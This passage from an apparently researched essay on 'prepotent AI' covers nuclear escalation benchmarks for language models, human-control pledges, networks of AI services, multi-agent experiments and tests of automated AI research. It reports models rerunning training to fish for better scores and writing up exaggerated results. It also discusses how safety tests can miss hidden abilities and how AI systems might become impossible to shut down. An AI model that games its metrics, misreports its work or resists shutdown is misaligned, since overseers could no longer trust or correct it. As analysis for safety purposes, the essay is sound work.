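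Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference. The result is still a reason to worry that a model would escalate when time is short.

A much larger study points to more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, varied the countries and wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had to choose between recommending no escalation and recommending the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

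| Result in the escalation scenarios | Figure |
|---|---|
| Answers recommending nuclear use | Under 2% for every model |
| Answers recommending a nuclear threat | 8 to 22%, depending on the model |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising the United States | 10% |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising North Korea | 31% |
| Prompts that got the same answer all five times | 43% |
| Prompts that got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | 24% |

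The two studies' results probably differ so much because Payne's models fought a long contest that they could lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time. Neither study shows how a model would behave in a real command centre, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Some of the differences between countries may also reflect real doctrine.

The inconsistency is the most useful finding for automated retaliation. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and diplomacy on the next, given the same facts, would be a poor replacement for Kahn's computer, which does the same thing every time. But it could still influence a war as an adviser. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons,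 but those promises don't prevent a model from drafting the options that a leader sees.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America noted that month that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

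In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but firmer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is a weaker commitment on each, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is "involved" in the decision but hardly controls it.

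Even a vague promise may be useful, since it gives officials on both sides a reason to object if somebody proposes a fully automatic system. Checking that the other side has kept it would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but removing a human from a chain of command might take only a software change.

### Does a doomsday machine count as prepotent AI?

Kahn's machine would be unsurvivable, and therefore prepotent too, but it is harder to say when it would become prepotent. Its owners could dismantle it before it was triggered, unless they had also designed it to go off if anyone tampered with it. Even then, under the unanimity condition nobody would drop five nuclear bombs on the United States, so only an accident could set the machine off. Until it goes off, the danger is largely a coordination failure.

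Once the computer has fired the device, no agreement can help. The machine becomes prepotent and unsurvivable at almost the same moment, and the whole transformation may be over within hours or days. This makes it awkward to apply a definition based on whether people could "stop or reverse" a change. An explosion is over too quickly to stop, so only whether people could reverse its effects matters. By that reasoning, any automated system that caused a sufficiently large and permanent disaster would count as prepotent.

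People might notice a machine economy as it expands, argue about it, sabotage parts of it or learn to live with what they could not prevent. With a doomsday machine, they would have to do anything useful before it fires. Anyone assessing a prepotent system should therefore state whether they are describing a single event or a continuing process, because advice about monitoring and gradual correction makes sense only for a process.

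A sceptic could also object that the definition no longer concerns AI, since the explosives do the damage and a mechanical fuse could replace the computer. Critch and Krueger's broad use of "AI system" barely covers a machine that counts to five, and hardly anyone worried about AI has such a machine in mind.

One reply is that if officers had to set off Kahn's device themselves, it would be just as destructive, but they could refuse. Automation removes that chance, so it contributes something essential even though it requires no intelligence. In a machine economy, automation would also account for much of the impact, because people could not do all that work at the same speed. The definition describes a way of losing control, and AI may supply anything from a crude trigger to nearly the whole system.

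The doomsday machine shows that prepotent AI need not be intelligent, but only because the weapon supplies the power. It gives no reason to think that progress in AI brings prepotence closer, since engineers could have built its computer in Kahn's day. Better AI matters here mainly because governments might trust it with a decision that they would never have left to a simple counting device.

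## Networks of specialised AI services

Unlike Kahn's doomsday machine, a network of AI services could be extremely capable as a whole, even if each service did only one job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI development leads more naturally to such networks than to a single superintelligent agent.

### Comprehensive AI services

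Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes in text and returns it in another language. It might draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to improve its translations. But the task is bounded, meaning that it ends when the translation is finished and uses limited time and computing power. Acquiring money or resisting a shutdown would not make the translation any better.

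Complex services combine simpler ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles that cover it. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are tasks that no service can do yet.

A network also needs a way to send each request to the right service. Software can represent tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar items close together, and then find the service nearest to the task. In 2018, the online retailer Alibaba was using this method to recommend products, on a scale of billions of items and customers.

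The most important service in Drexler's model is the development of new services. If no existing service can handle a request, development services choose a design, train a new system, test it and add it to the network. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new abilities, which no single system has to contain. For example, the translation service, which cannot build other services, could be built by services that cannot translate.

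As the gaps in its coverage close, the network approaches what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which would cover everything people might want from a superintelligence. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler explains that comprehensiveness has the role in CAIS that generality has in AGI.

Such a network need not behave like one agent. Some services might propose plans while others look for flaws in them, and rival services might compete for the same work. Drexler points out that even a group of rational agents need not act as if it had a single set of goals.

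Drexler offered the model both as a forecast and as advice on building AI safely. The forecast has held up only in part. He expected broad ability to come from combining separate systems, but a single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Companies still adapt these language models to particular jobs and connect them to other software, so general models have become components of service networks rather than replacing them.

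Drexler thought the danger remained under this model. People could use the services to build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for more research on when this would happen.

### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI alone. Drexler mostly described services that people develop on purpose, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry most about general ability that emerges without anyone planning it.

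They illustrate the division of labour with a financial report that may be too much for any single agent:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In a larger network, agents would route each task to whichever agent had the best skills or tools for it. If no agent could do a task alone, several could work on it together or break it into smaller parts. The network could therefore overcome the limits of individual agents, such as how much text a model can handle at once.

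Agents from different companies can work together only if they can exchange requests and results. If 100 agents each needed a custom connection to 100 tools, engineers would have to build 10,000 connections. With a shared standard, they would adapt each agent and each tool once, for a total of 200 adaptations. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

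Their economic argument is that the most powerful models cost too much for most jobs. A company that wants software to read invoices will probably choose a cheap model that does it well enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. How fast the network grows would then depend on how easily businesses can connect agents and reorganise work around them. If that became almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

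This is a good reason to expect many specialised agents, but a weaker reason to expect general ability to appear in a network first. A business can use cheap models for routine work and still pay for a single powerful model when it needs one. The gaps in individual models are also closing, which leaves less for a network to add. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions an AI project that moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

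### Why there may be no arrival date

Developers can't test a network of agents from many companies before release, as they can a single model, because the network has no release date and its members change all the time.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, in enough areas of thought to count as general intelligence. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also watch for stable, closely connected clusters of agents, which they call "intelligence cores".

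The change could be sudden, since a better orchestrator might make thousands of existing agents far more useful without altering any of them. But general ability might also build up gradually as agents gain skills and connections, and any date given for its arrival would then be arbitrary. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival", and they recommend monitoring trends as well as setting thresholds.

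Their proposal does not specify how many areas are enough. Tracking collaborations would also require records from many companies, which may not want to share them.

### When extra agents help

Adding agents to a group does not reliably make it more capable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups in 260 experimental set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the groups had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. Some groups had a coordinator, some exchanged messages as equals, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately before a program joined their answers.

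| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best type of group | Change with the worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the best groups of agents raised the success rate from the single agent's 35% to 63%. Across all the tasks and types of group, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3%.

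Financial analysis suits a group of agents because they can study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the wall. A group with a coordinator gave one agent the recipe and told another to check materials that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used computing power that a single agent could have spent on the task.

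Adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass this threshold on more tasks, which counts against the patchwork hypothesis. But the threshold is only a rough guide. One type of group did better than a single agent at office work even though the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

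Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, whereas the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The experiments used at most four agents and held total computing power constant. In a real network, each new agent can bring its own computing power, so the results do not rule out large gains from adding agents. They do show that connecting agents helps only if the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

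Larger groups have more connections to manage. If every agent communicates with every other, *n* agents have

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

connections. That is 6 for four agents and about 50 million for 10,000. A single coordinator would reduce the second number to 9,999, but would then have to deal with all those agents itself. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, notes that researchers have blamed the limits of larger groups on repeated work, too little variety and rising coordination costs. It adds that few studies have examined the size of a group, its coordination costs and its performance together.

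### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A very large group of agents has nevertheless solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

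About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent.

The result shows that coordination on this scale is possible, at least when a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence for patchwork AGI because OpenAI describes using an internal model, so the agents probably had similar abilities rather than each supplying something the others lacked. To find out how much the number of agents mattered, researchers would have to give the same computing power to a smaller group.

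A single developer, OpenAI, also chose the problem, ran the agents and could have stopped them at any time. This makes the group very different from a network of agents that belong to thousands of owners.

Falling costs could let many more people run groups like this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They imagine a world in which almost anyone could pay for a run like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. No single company could then stop all such groups.

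### What separate tests can miss

Testing the members of a network one by one can miss what they can do together. In the financial example, the four agents together could easily produce a report that each might fail to produce alone.

The same could happen with prepotence. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system becomes prepotent by using Group B's algorithm. Separate tests beforehand would have shown that the system lacked a key ability and that the algorithm could not act in the world.

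Critch and Krueger classify a prepotent network of AI services as a case of uncoordinated development, because no single team is mainly responsible for it. They compare it with carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the combined danger. Published algorithms and available hardware could similarly build up as "AI pollution" until some combination of them was prepotent. They recommend assessing what publicly available tools could do together.

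Nobody could test every combination of services. A set of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ groups of all sizes. Most combinations would be useless, so testers could begin with those that people and agents use. But in Critch and Krueger's example, the dangerous combination is new, so testers who looked only at combinations already in use would find it too late.

Unrecognised prepotence is a separate category in their paper, covering cases in which a single team does not realise that its technology is or will become prepotent. The developers might never test for it, test badly, stop paying attention after release, or see what is happening without understanding its consequences. Their safety measures would then rest on false assumptions about what the system could do, which makes a deadly outcome more likely.

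Selection could make prepotence harder to recognise. If companies withdraw every service that does badly on a safety test, the remaining services will include safe ones and any whose dangerous abilities the test cannot detect. Critch and Krueger point out that systems could come to hide their abilities in this way without any intention to deceive.

In their scheme, a network without a single developer falls under uncoordinated development, but people could fail to recognise its prepotence for the same reasons. They might be even more likely to, because no team would be responsible for checking the whole network. These arguments explain how tests could miss a danger, but they don't show that dangerous combinations are common. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, putting agents together often made them less capable.

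### Is "without AGI" only a matter of words?

If a network can do everything people can, it seems natural to call it an AGI. Its internal structure would then be an engineering detail, and "prepotence without AGI" would only mean prepotence with an unusual kind of AGI.

Drexler accepts much of this, writing that a broad, integrated set of services that can be extended "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". Tomašev and colleagues put "AGI" in the name of their hypothesis. A complete network is therefore not an example of prepotence without general capability, so Critch and Krueger need other cases to support that part of their claim.

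Even if the objection is right, the network is still not a single system with one owner, one test and one date of arrival, as many plans for controlling AI require. A laboratory cannot lock up a network whose parts belong to other people the way it can lock up the weights of one dangerous model. A law that requires developers to test their largest models might never apply to a network of small ones. Governments that planned to act when a company announced AGI could wait indefinitely, because no company would have built it.

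An incomplete network might also become prepotent before anyone would call it an AGI. Transforming the Earth takes engineering, mining and manufacturing, but not the ability to write a good novel or teach a child to read. However, the network would have to deal with unexpected problems, including people's efforts to stop it. This would probably require either very broad skills or the ability to develop new services as needed, so the difference between such a network and an AGI might be small.

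### Could people switch off the network?

Translations, financial reports and proofs have little effect on the Earth until someone acts on them. To meet the impact criterion, a network would have to direct physical work on an enormous scale, for example through automated firms. The services Drexler has in mind include engineering design, scientific research and long-term planning, so a comprehensive network could plausibly have that much influence. But if it designed much cheaper power stations and factories, and people chose to build them all over the world, people could still stop building them, even though the effects might rival those of the industrial revolution.

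Today's networks do not meet the unstoppability criterion. They run on computers that people own, maintain and can turn off, so all the owners together could stop a network. One company or country would find this very hard, because a network has no central switch and other agents could send work elsewhere if one company withdrew its service.

A network that still relied on people would be easier to stop. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people might do some specialised or physical tasks for a patchwork AGI. They would still count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. If the human tasks were essential, people could stop the network by refusing to do them.

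Drexler gives two reasons to think people would stay in control. Bounded services have no use for self-preservation, and competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. He argues that speed matters in trading and combat, but that strategic choices leave people time to compare advice from several systems. In Critch's discussion with Christiano, however, company directors do hand over such decisions, because consulting them slows the company down. Drexler's argument is convincing for decisions that take months anyway, such as where to build a factory, but it is weaker if rivals can change their whole strategy in an afternoon.

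A network of AI services, like a machine economy, would become unstoppable only if it could maintain its own hardware and keep running against its owners' wishes. Bounded services would not do this by themselves, but people might add agents with open-ended goals, or the services might gradually start to behave this way.

The danger would be harder to avoid if a network's general ability built up gradually. People need a reason to agree to stop the network, and without a clear turning point they may not see a reason until it no longer depends on them. Failing to notice what the network can do does not by itself make it prepotent, but it can delay the decision to stop it.

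Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in partly closed markets. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check code, payments and messages before these affected real systems. These checks would give people a fixed point at which to intervene, like the pause that stopped the fall in E-mini prices. The checks would work only if most agents stayed inside such markets, but agents outside them would be faster and cheaper to use.

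## Automated scientific and AI research

The most important service in Drexler's model is the one that develops new services. A system that could do all research and engineering could develop not only software but also power stations, factories and weapons. Critch and Krueger call this ability technological autonomy.

This is a high standard, since the system would have to outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined. A program that made human engineers ten times faster would not qualify.

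### Two routes to prepotence

A technologically autonomous system might build another AI system that is prepotent if those in charge of it, such as a company's managers or a government, directed it to, or if doing so served its own objectives. The research system could stay in its data centre and be easy to turn off, while people lost control of the system it had built.

It could also become prepotent itself, by expanding its scientific work in the physical world until humans could not contend with it. Critch and Krueger compare this with the way other animals cannot contend with human industry. The comparison does not depend on hostile machines, since people build motorways that harm hedgehogs without intending to. But people would start from a much stronger position than hedgehogs, because they would own the land, power supply and equipment the system needed.

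### Karnofsky's process

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a similar idea called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI, either one system or a collection of systems, that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology.

Developers might train some AI systems to write papers and others to design manufacturing processes. One "judge" could learn to recognise original ideas and another to find errors, and their verdicts could help train a better paper-writing system. Manager systems would assign the work. Karnofsky expected companies to sell many AI products for different purposes until some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person, without anyone planning this as a single project.

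He used the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, and thought "something narrower" would be enough to make this century the most important in history. A PASTA system would not need to be able to raise a child or win an election, but research is still a broad domain. It involves reading the literature, noticing what is missing, choosing a problem, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. A system that could do this in every science would have most of what people usually mean by general intelligence.

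In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky later identified what he considered the weakest point in his argument. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. Automating 99% of research could then have far less effect than automating all of it.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the remaining work matters. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

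1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If automation cuts half of a project's time to almost nothing, the project goes about twice as fast. If it cuts 99% of the time to almost nothing, the project goes about a hundred times as fast. These are shares of time rather than of tasks, so a single clinical trial or chip factory that takes years can limit the speedup.

Karnofsky replies that only a few fields would need such extreme automation. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might set off explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. These fields leave out medicine and most of the economy, but they still include heavy industry. He concedes that he has not shown in detail how AI would get past the bottlenecks.

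### Which skills the argument needs

How narrow the system could be depends on which parts of research it has to do itself.

| Skill | How mistakes come to light | Needed to build better AI? | Needed for physical expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A computer can check every step | Occasionally | Occasionally |
| Writing code | Tests, often within minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing problems and experiments | Results, sometimes years later | Yes | Yes |
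| Running physical laboratories | Slow tests that use up materials | Not while people supply the chips | Yes |

These are broad categories. The research group Epoch AI has divided the research workflow of a frontier AI company alone into more than sixty tasks.

In mathematics, AI can be far more capable than it is in other areas. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean. They also mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups quantum computers can offer.

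Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but technological autonomy would require comparable success across science and engineering. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Success in mathematics is therefore little evidence of how soon AI could run a steelworks.

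Coding has also advanced quickly. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most of the people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. If so, AI already has many of the skills it needs to improve itself. Three tests in 2026 examined the other parts of AI research.

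### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the result. The model under test then proposes another experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks all come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

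Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with the same model writing their code. Each task had at least two experts, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated a compute multiplier,

chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed,

for reaching the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign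 of acceleration.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions, most of which combined published methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the test cannot settle whether AI is less inventive than people.

The tasks also came with a reliable score, which real research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts always had the score, and they might also have done worse without it.

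### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI models can invent a training technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for this task. The standard was SDPO, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

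GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training, and it apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated the results and their novelty, so people would have to check such work closely before building on it.

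Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to know about SDPO from their training data but still did not match it, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea well. The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another.

Most research does not start with a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for chips, and full web access. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in data that could mislead a model built for tables. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

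The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget.

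The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made their grading harsher. Two papers are also a small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments.

Opus 4.8 took part in both studies, and its multiplier in TasteVal was 0.84. It chose experiments almost as efficiently as the best expert when it had a score to improve, but did poor research when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

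### Is research judgement a narrow skill?

Models seem to be weaker at deciding which ideas deserve attention. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models identified the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well models predict human choices, so a good idea that no researcher published would count as a miss.

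In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 chose between pairs of AI safety proposals and agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement between humans was 77%.

But it may be possible to train this judgement separately. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' publication decisions. The trained models judged research pitches in management better than human experts and better than eleven frontier models, which barely beat chance. This supports Karnofsky's idea of separate judges within a larger process. However, a model trained to predict what journals accept may also learn their prejudices, and management research is very different from designing robots.

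### Laboratories and untested ideas

Scientists outside AI often have to wait for equipment, materials and living things. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a greater need to check AI's output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall notes that AI has helped much less in the laboratory.

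Records of how scientists use ChatGPT are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates. The backlog finding is more convincing because it is awkward for a company that wants to show that its products speed up science.

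These delays matter less for AI research, because most of its experiments run on computers. A system that was good only at AI research could build other systems with the skills it lacked, while people did the laboratory work at first. In that case, the process could begin with fairly narrow AI, even if the systems that eventually transformed the Earth were much broader.

### When AI improves AI

AI research can feed back on itself, since better AI can find better ways to make AI. Karnofsky describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. People are currently the bottleneck because their numbers grow slowly and AI cannot yet do everything they do.

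OpenAI has already used one model to help train another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a short prompt to find training settings, select chips and run the training script. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks. This is a real contribution to the loop of AI improving AI, but it is engineering work that models already do well.

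Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose that AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. If *q* is not 1, *n* doublings take

12 × (1 − *q*^*n*)/(1 − *q*) months.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years with *q* = 0.8, and any number of doublings would take less than five years. Ten doublings take ten years if every doubling takes 12 months, and 26 years with *q* = 1.2.

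Growth that keeps accelerating in this way is called hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits and other frictions to slow it well before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would happen. That curve could still level off far above human ability. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, consider the data behind this debate less reliable than most people realise and call for experiments to improve it.

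Computing power is one possible limit. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Choosing experiments better would ease the shortage, and a TasteVal multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to running the same experiments on a chip 2.3 times as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with one chip at a time, whereas frontier research involves running many large experiments in parallel.

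Physical production is harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, has grown about tenfold a year. Algorithms contributed a factor of about 3, investment 2.5 and better hardware 1.5. Automated software research would directly accelerate only the algorithms. Investment and hardware together multiply computing power by nearly four each year, and they depend on money, factories and electricity. A research loop confined to existing data centres would slow down when the supply of new chips did, unless it improved algorithms fast enough to compensate.

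### Switching off the research and stopping its results

A research system in a data centre would not meet the unstoppability criterion, even if it were better at science than all of humanity together, because people could switch it off. They would have to do so before it spread to computers they could not find or gained machines that could protect it.

Many people might want to keep an automated research system running. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research first, which gives them a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. Patients waiting for a treatment and governments afraid of falling behind might also oppose a shutdown. Even strong opposition would be a coordination failure, because the unanimity condition assumes that all these people change their minds.

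The results of automated research could plausibly meet the impact criterion if people or machines used them on a large enough scale, since new technology drove the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Published knowledge is almost impossible to withdraw, but a design for a dangerous machine has no effect if everyone agrees not to build the machine. To be unstoppable, the research would have to produce something that keeps going without human help, such as self-maintaining factories, or something that does irreversible damage immediately, such as a weapon.

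Suppose an automated laboratory designs a microbe to break down plastic waste. A company releases it, and it spreads through the oceans and begins to destroy marine life. Closing every data centre in the world would not stop it. The microbe is not itself an AI system, so whether this is a case of prepotent AI depends on whether the laboratory's AI "brought about" the change, a question that Critch and Krueger left open. If it did, an AI system could be prepotent even after people had switched it off.

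The best time to intervene would be before the company released the microbe. Today people usually have to make and test what an AI designs, which slows research but gives them a chance to refuse. Fully automated laboratories and factories would remove both the delay and the chance to refuse.

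## What the cases share, and whether generality or agency is needed

No AI system known today is prepotent, and the six cases fall short for different reasons. The table applies the four questions to each case. Trading programs and the doomsday machine have separate rows because the answers for them are nearly opposite.

| Case | Could its impact match humanity's? | Could a united humanity stop it? | What keeps it going | Generality and agency | Evidence |
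|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying software | Only if it controlled or built physical machines | Yes, at present | Copying, neglect | Conficker narrow, 2026 worm broader; many separate copies | Events, experiments |
| Persuasion tools | Only through what people do or hand over | Yes | Division, attachment | Narrow feeds, broad chatbots; no goal needed | Experiments, one event |
| Automated economy | Yes, if it kept expanding | Perhaps not, once it could sustain and defend itself | Competition, then dependence | Broad as a whole; no single agent | Scenarios |
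| Trading programs | No | Yes | Speed, competition | Narrow; no common plan | Event |
| Doomsday machine | Yes | Not after it fires | Deliberate design | Almost no intelligence; no planning | Scenario |
| Network of AI services | Yes, if it directed physical work | Yes, at present | Scattered ownership, dependence | Broad as a whole; no single agent needed | Experiments, scenarios |
| Automated research | Through what it invents | The research, yes; its products, perhaps not | Demand for results, products that spread or last | Broad across research; may be many systems | Experiments, scenarios |

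The evidence gets weaker as the possible impact grows. Conficker and the 2010 crash happened, but neither came close to transforming the Earth. The experiments test individual capabilities, such as whether a language model can copy itself onto an unprotected computer. A self-sustaining machine economy exists only in stories and arguments.

### What replaces a planning agent

A planning agent could stay in control by noticing that people meant to switch it off and working out how to prevent them. In the six cases, copying, competition, human dependence, speed and deliberate design each partly replace this planning by making the systems harder to switch off.

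Conficker reinfected machines that had been cleaned but not patched because other copies kept spreading; no copy needed to detect the clean-up. Similarly, competition keeps the companies in the Production Web automating without anyone planning to displace people.

People who depend on machines have a reason to protect them. Critch and Krueger also describe "enfeeblement", in which people grow physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. They recommend tracking abilities such as attention span, literacy and numeracy, so that people would notice a widespread decline. Without such checks, people who began relying on machines for convenience could become unable to manage without them.

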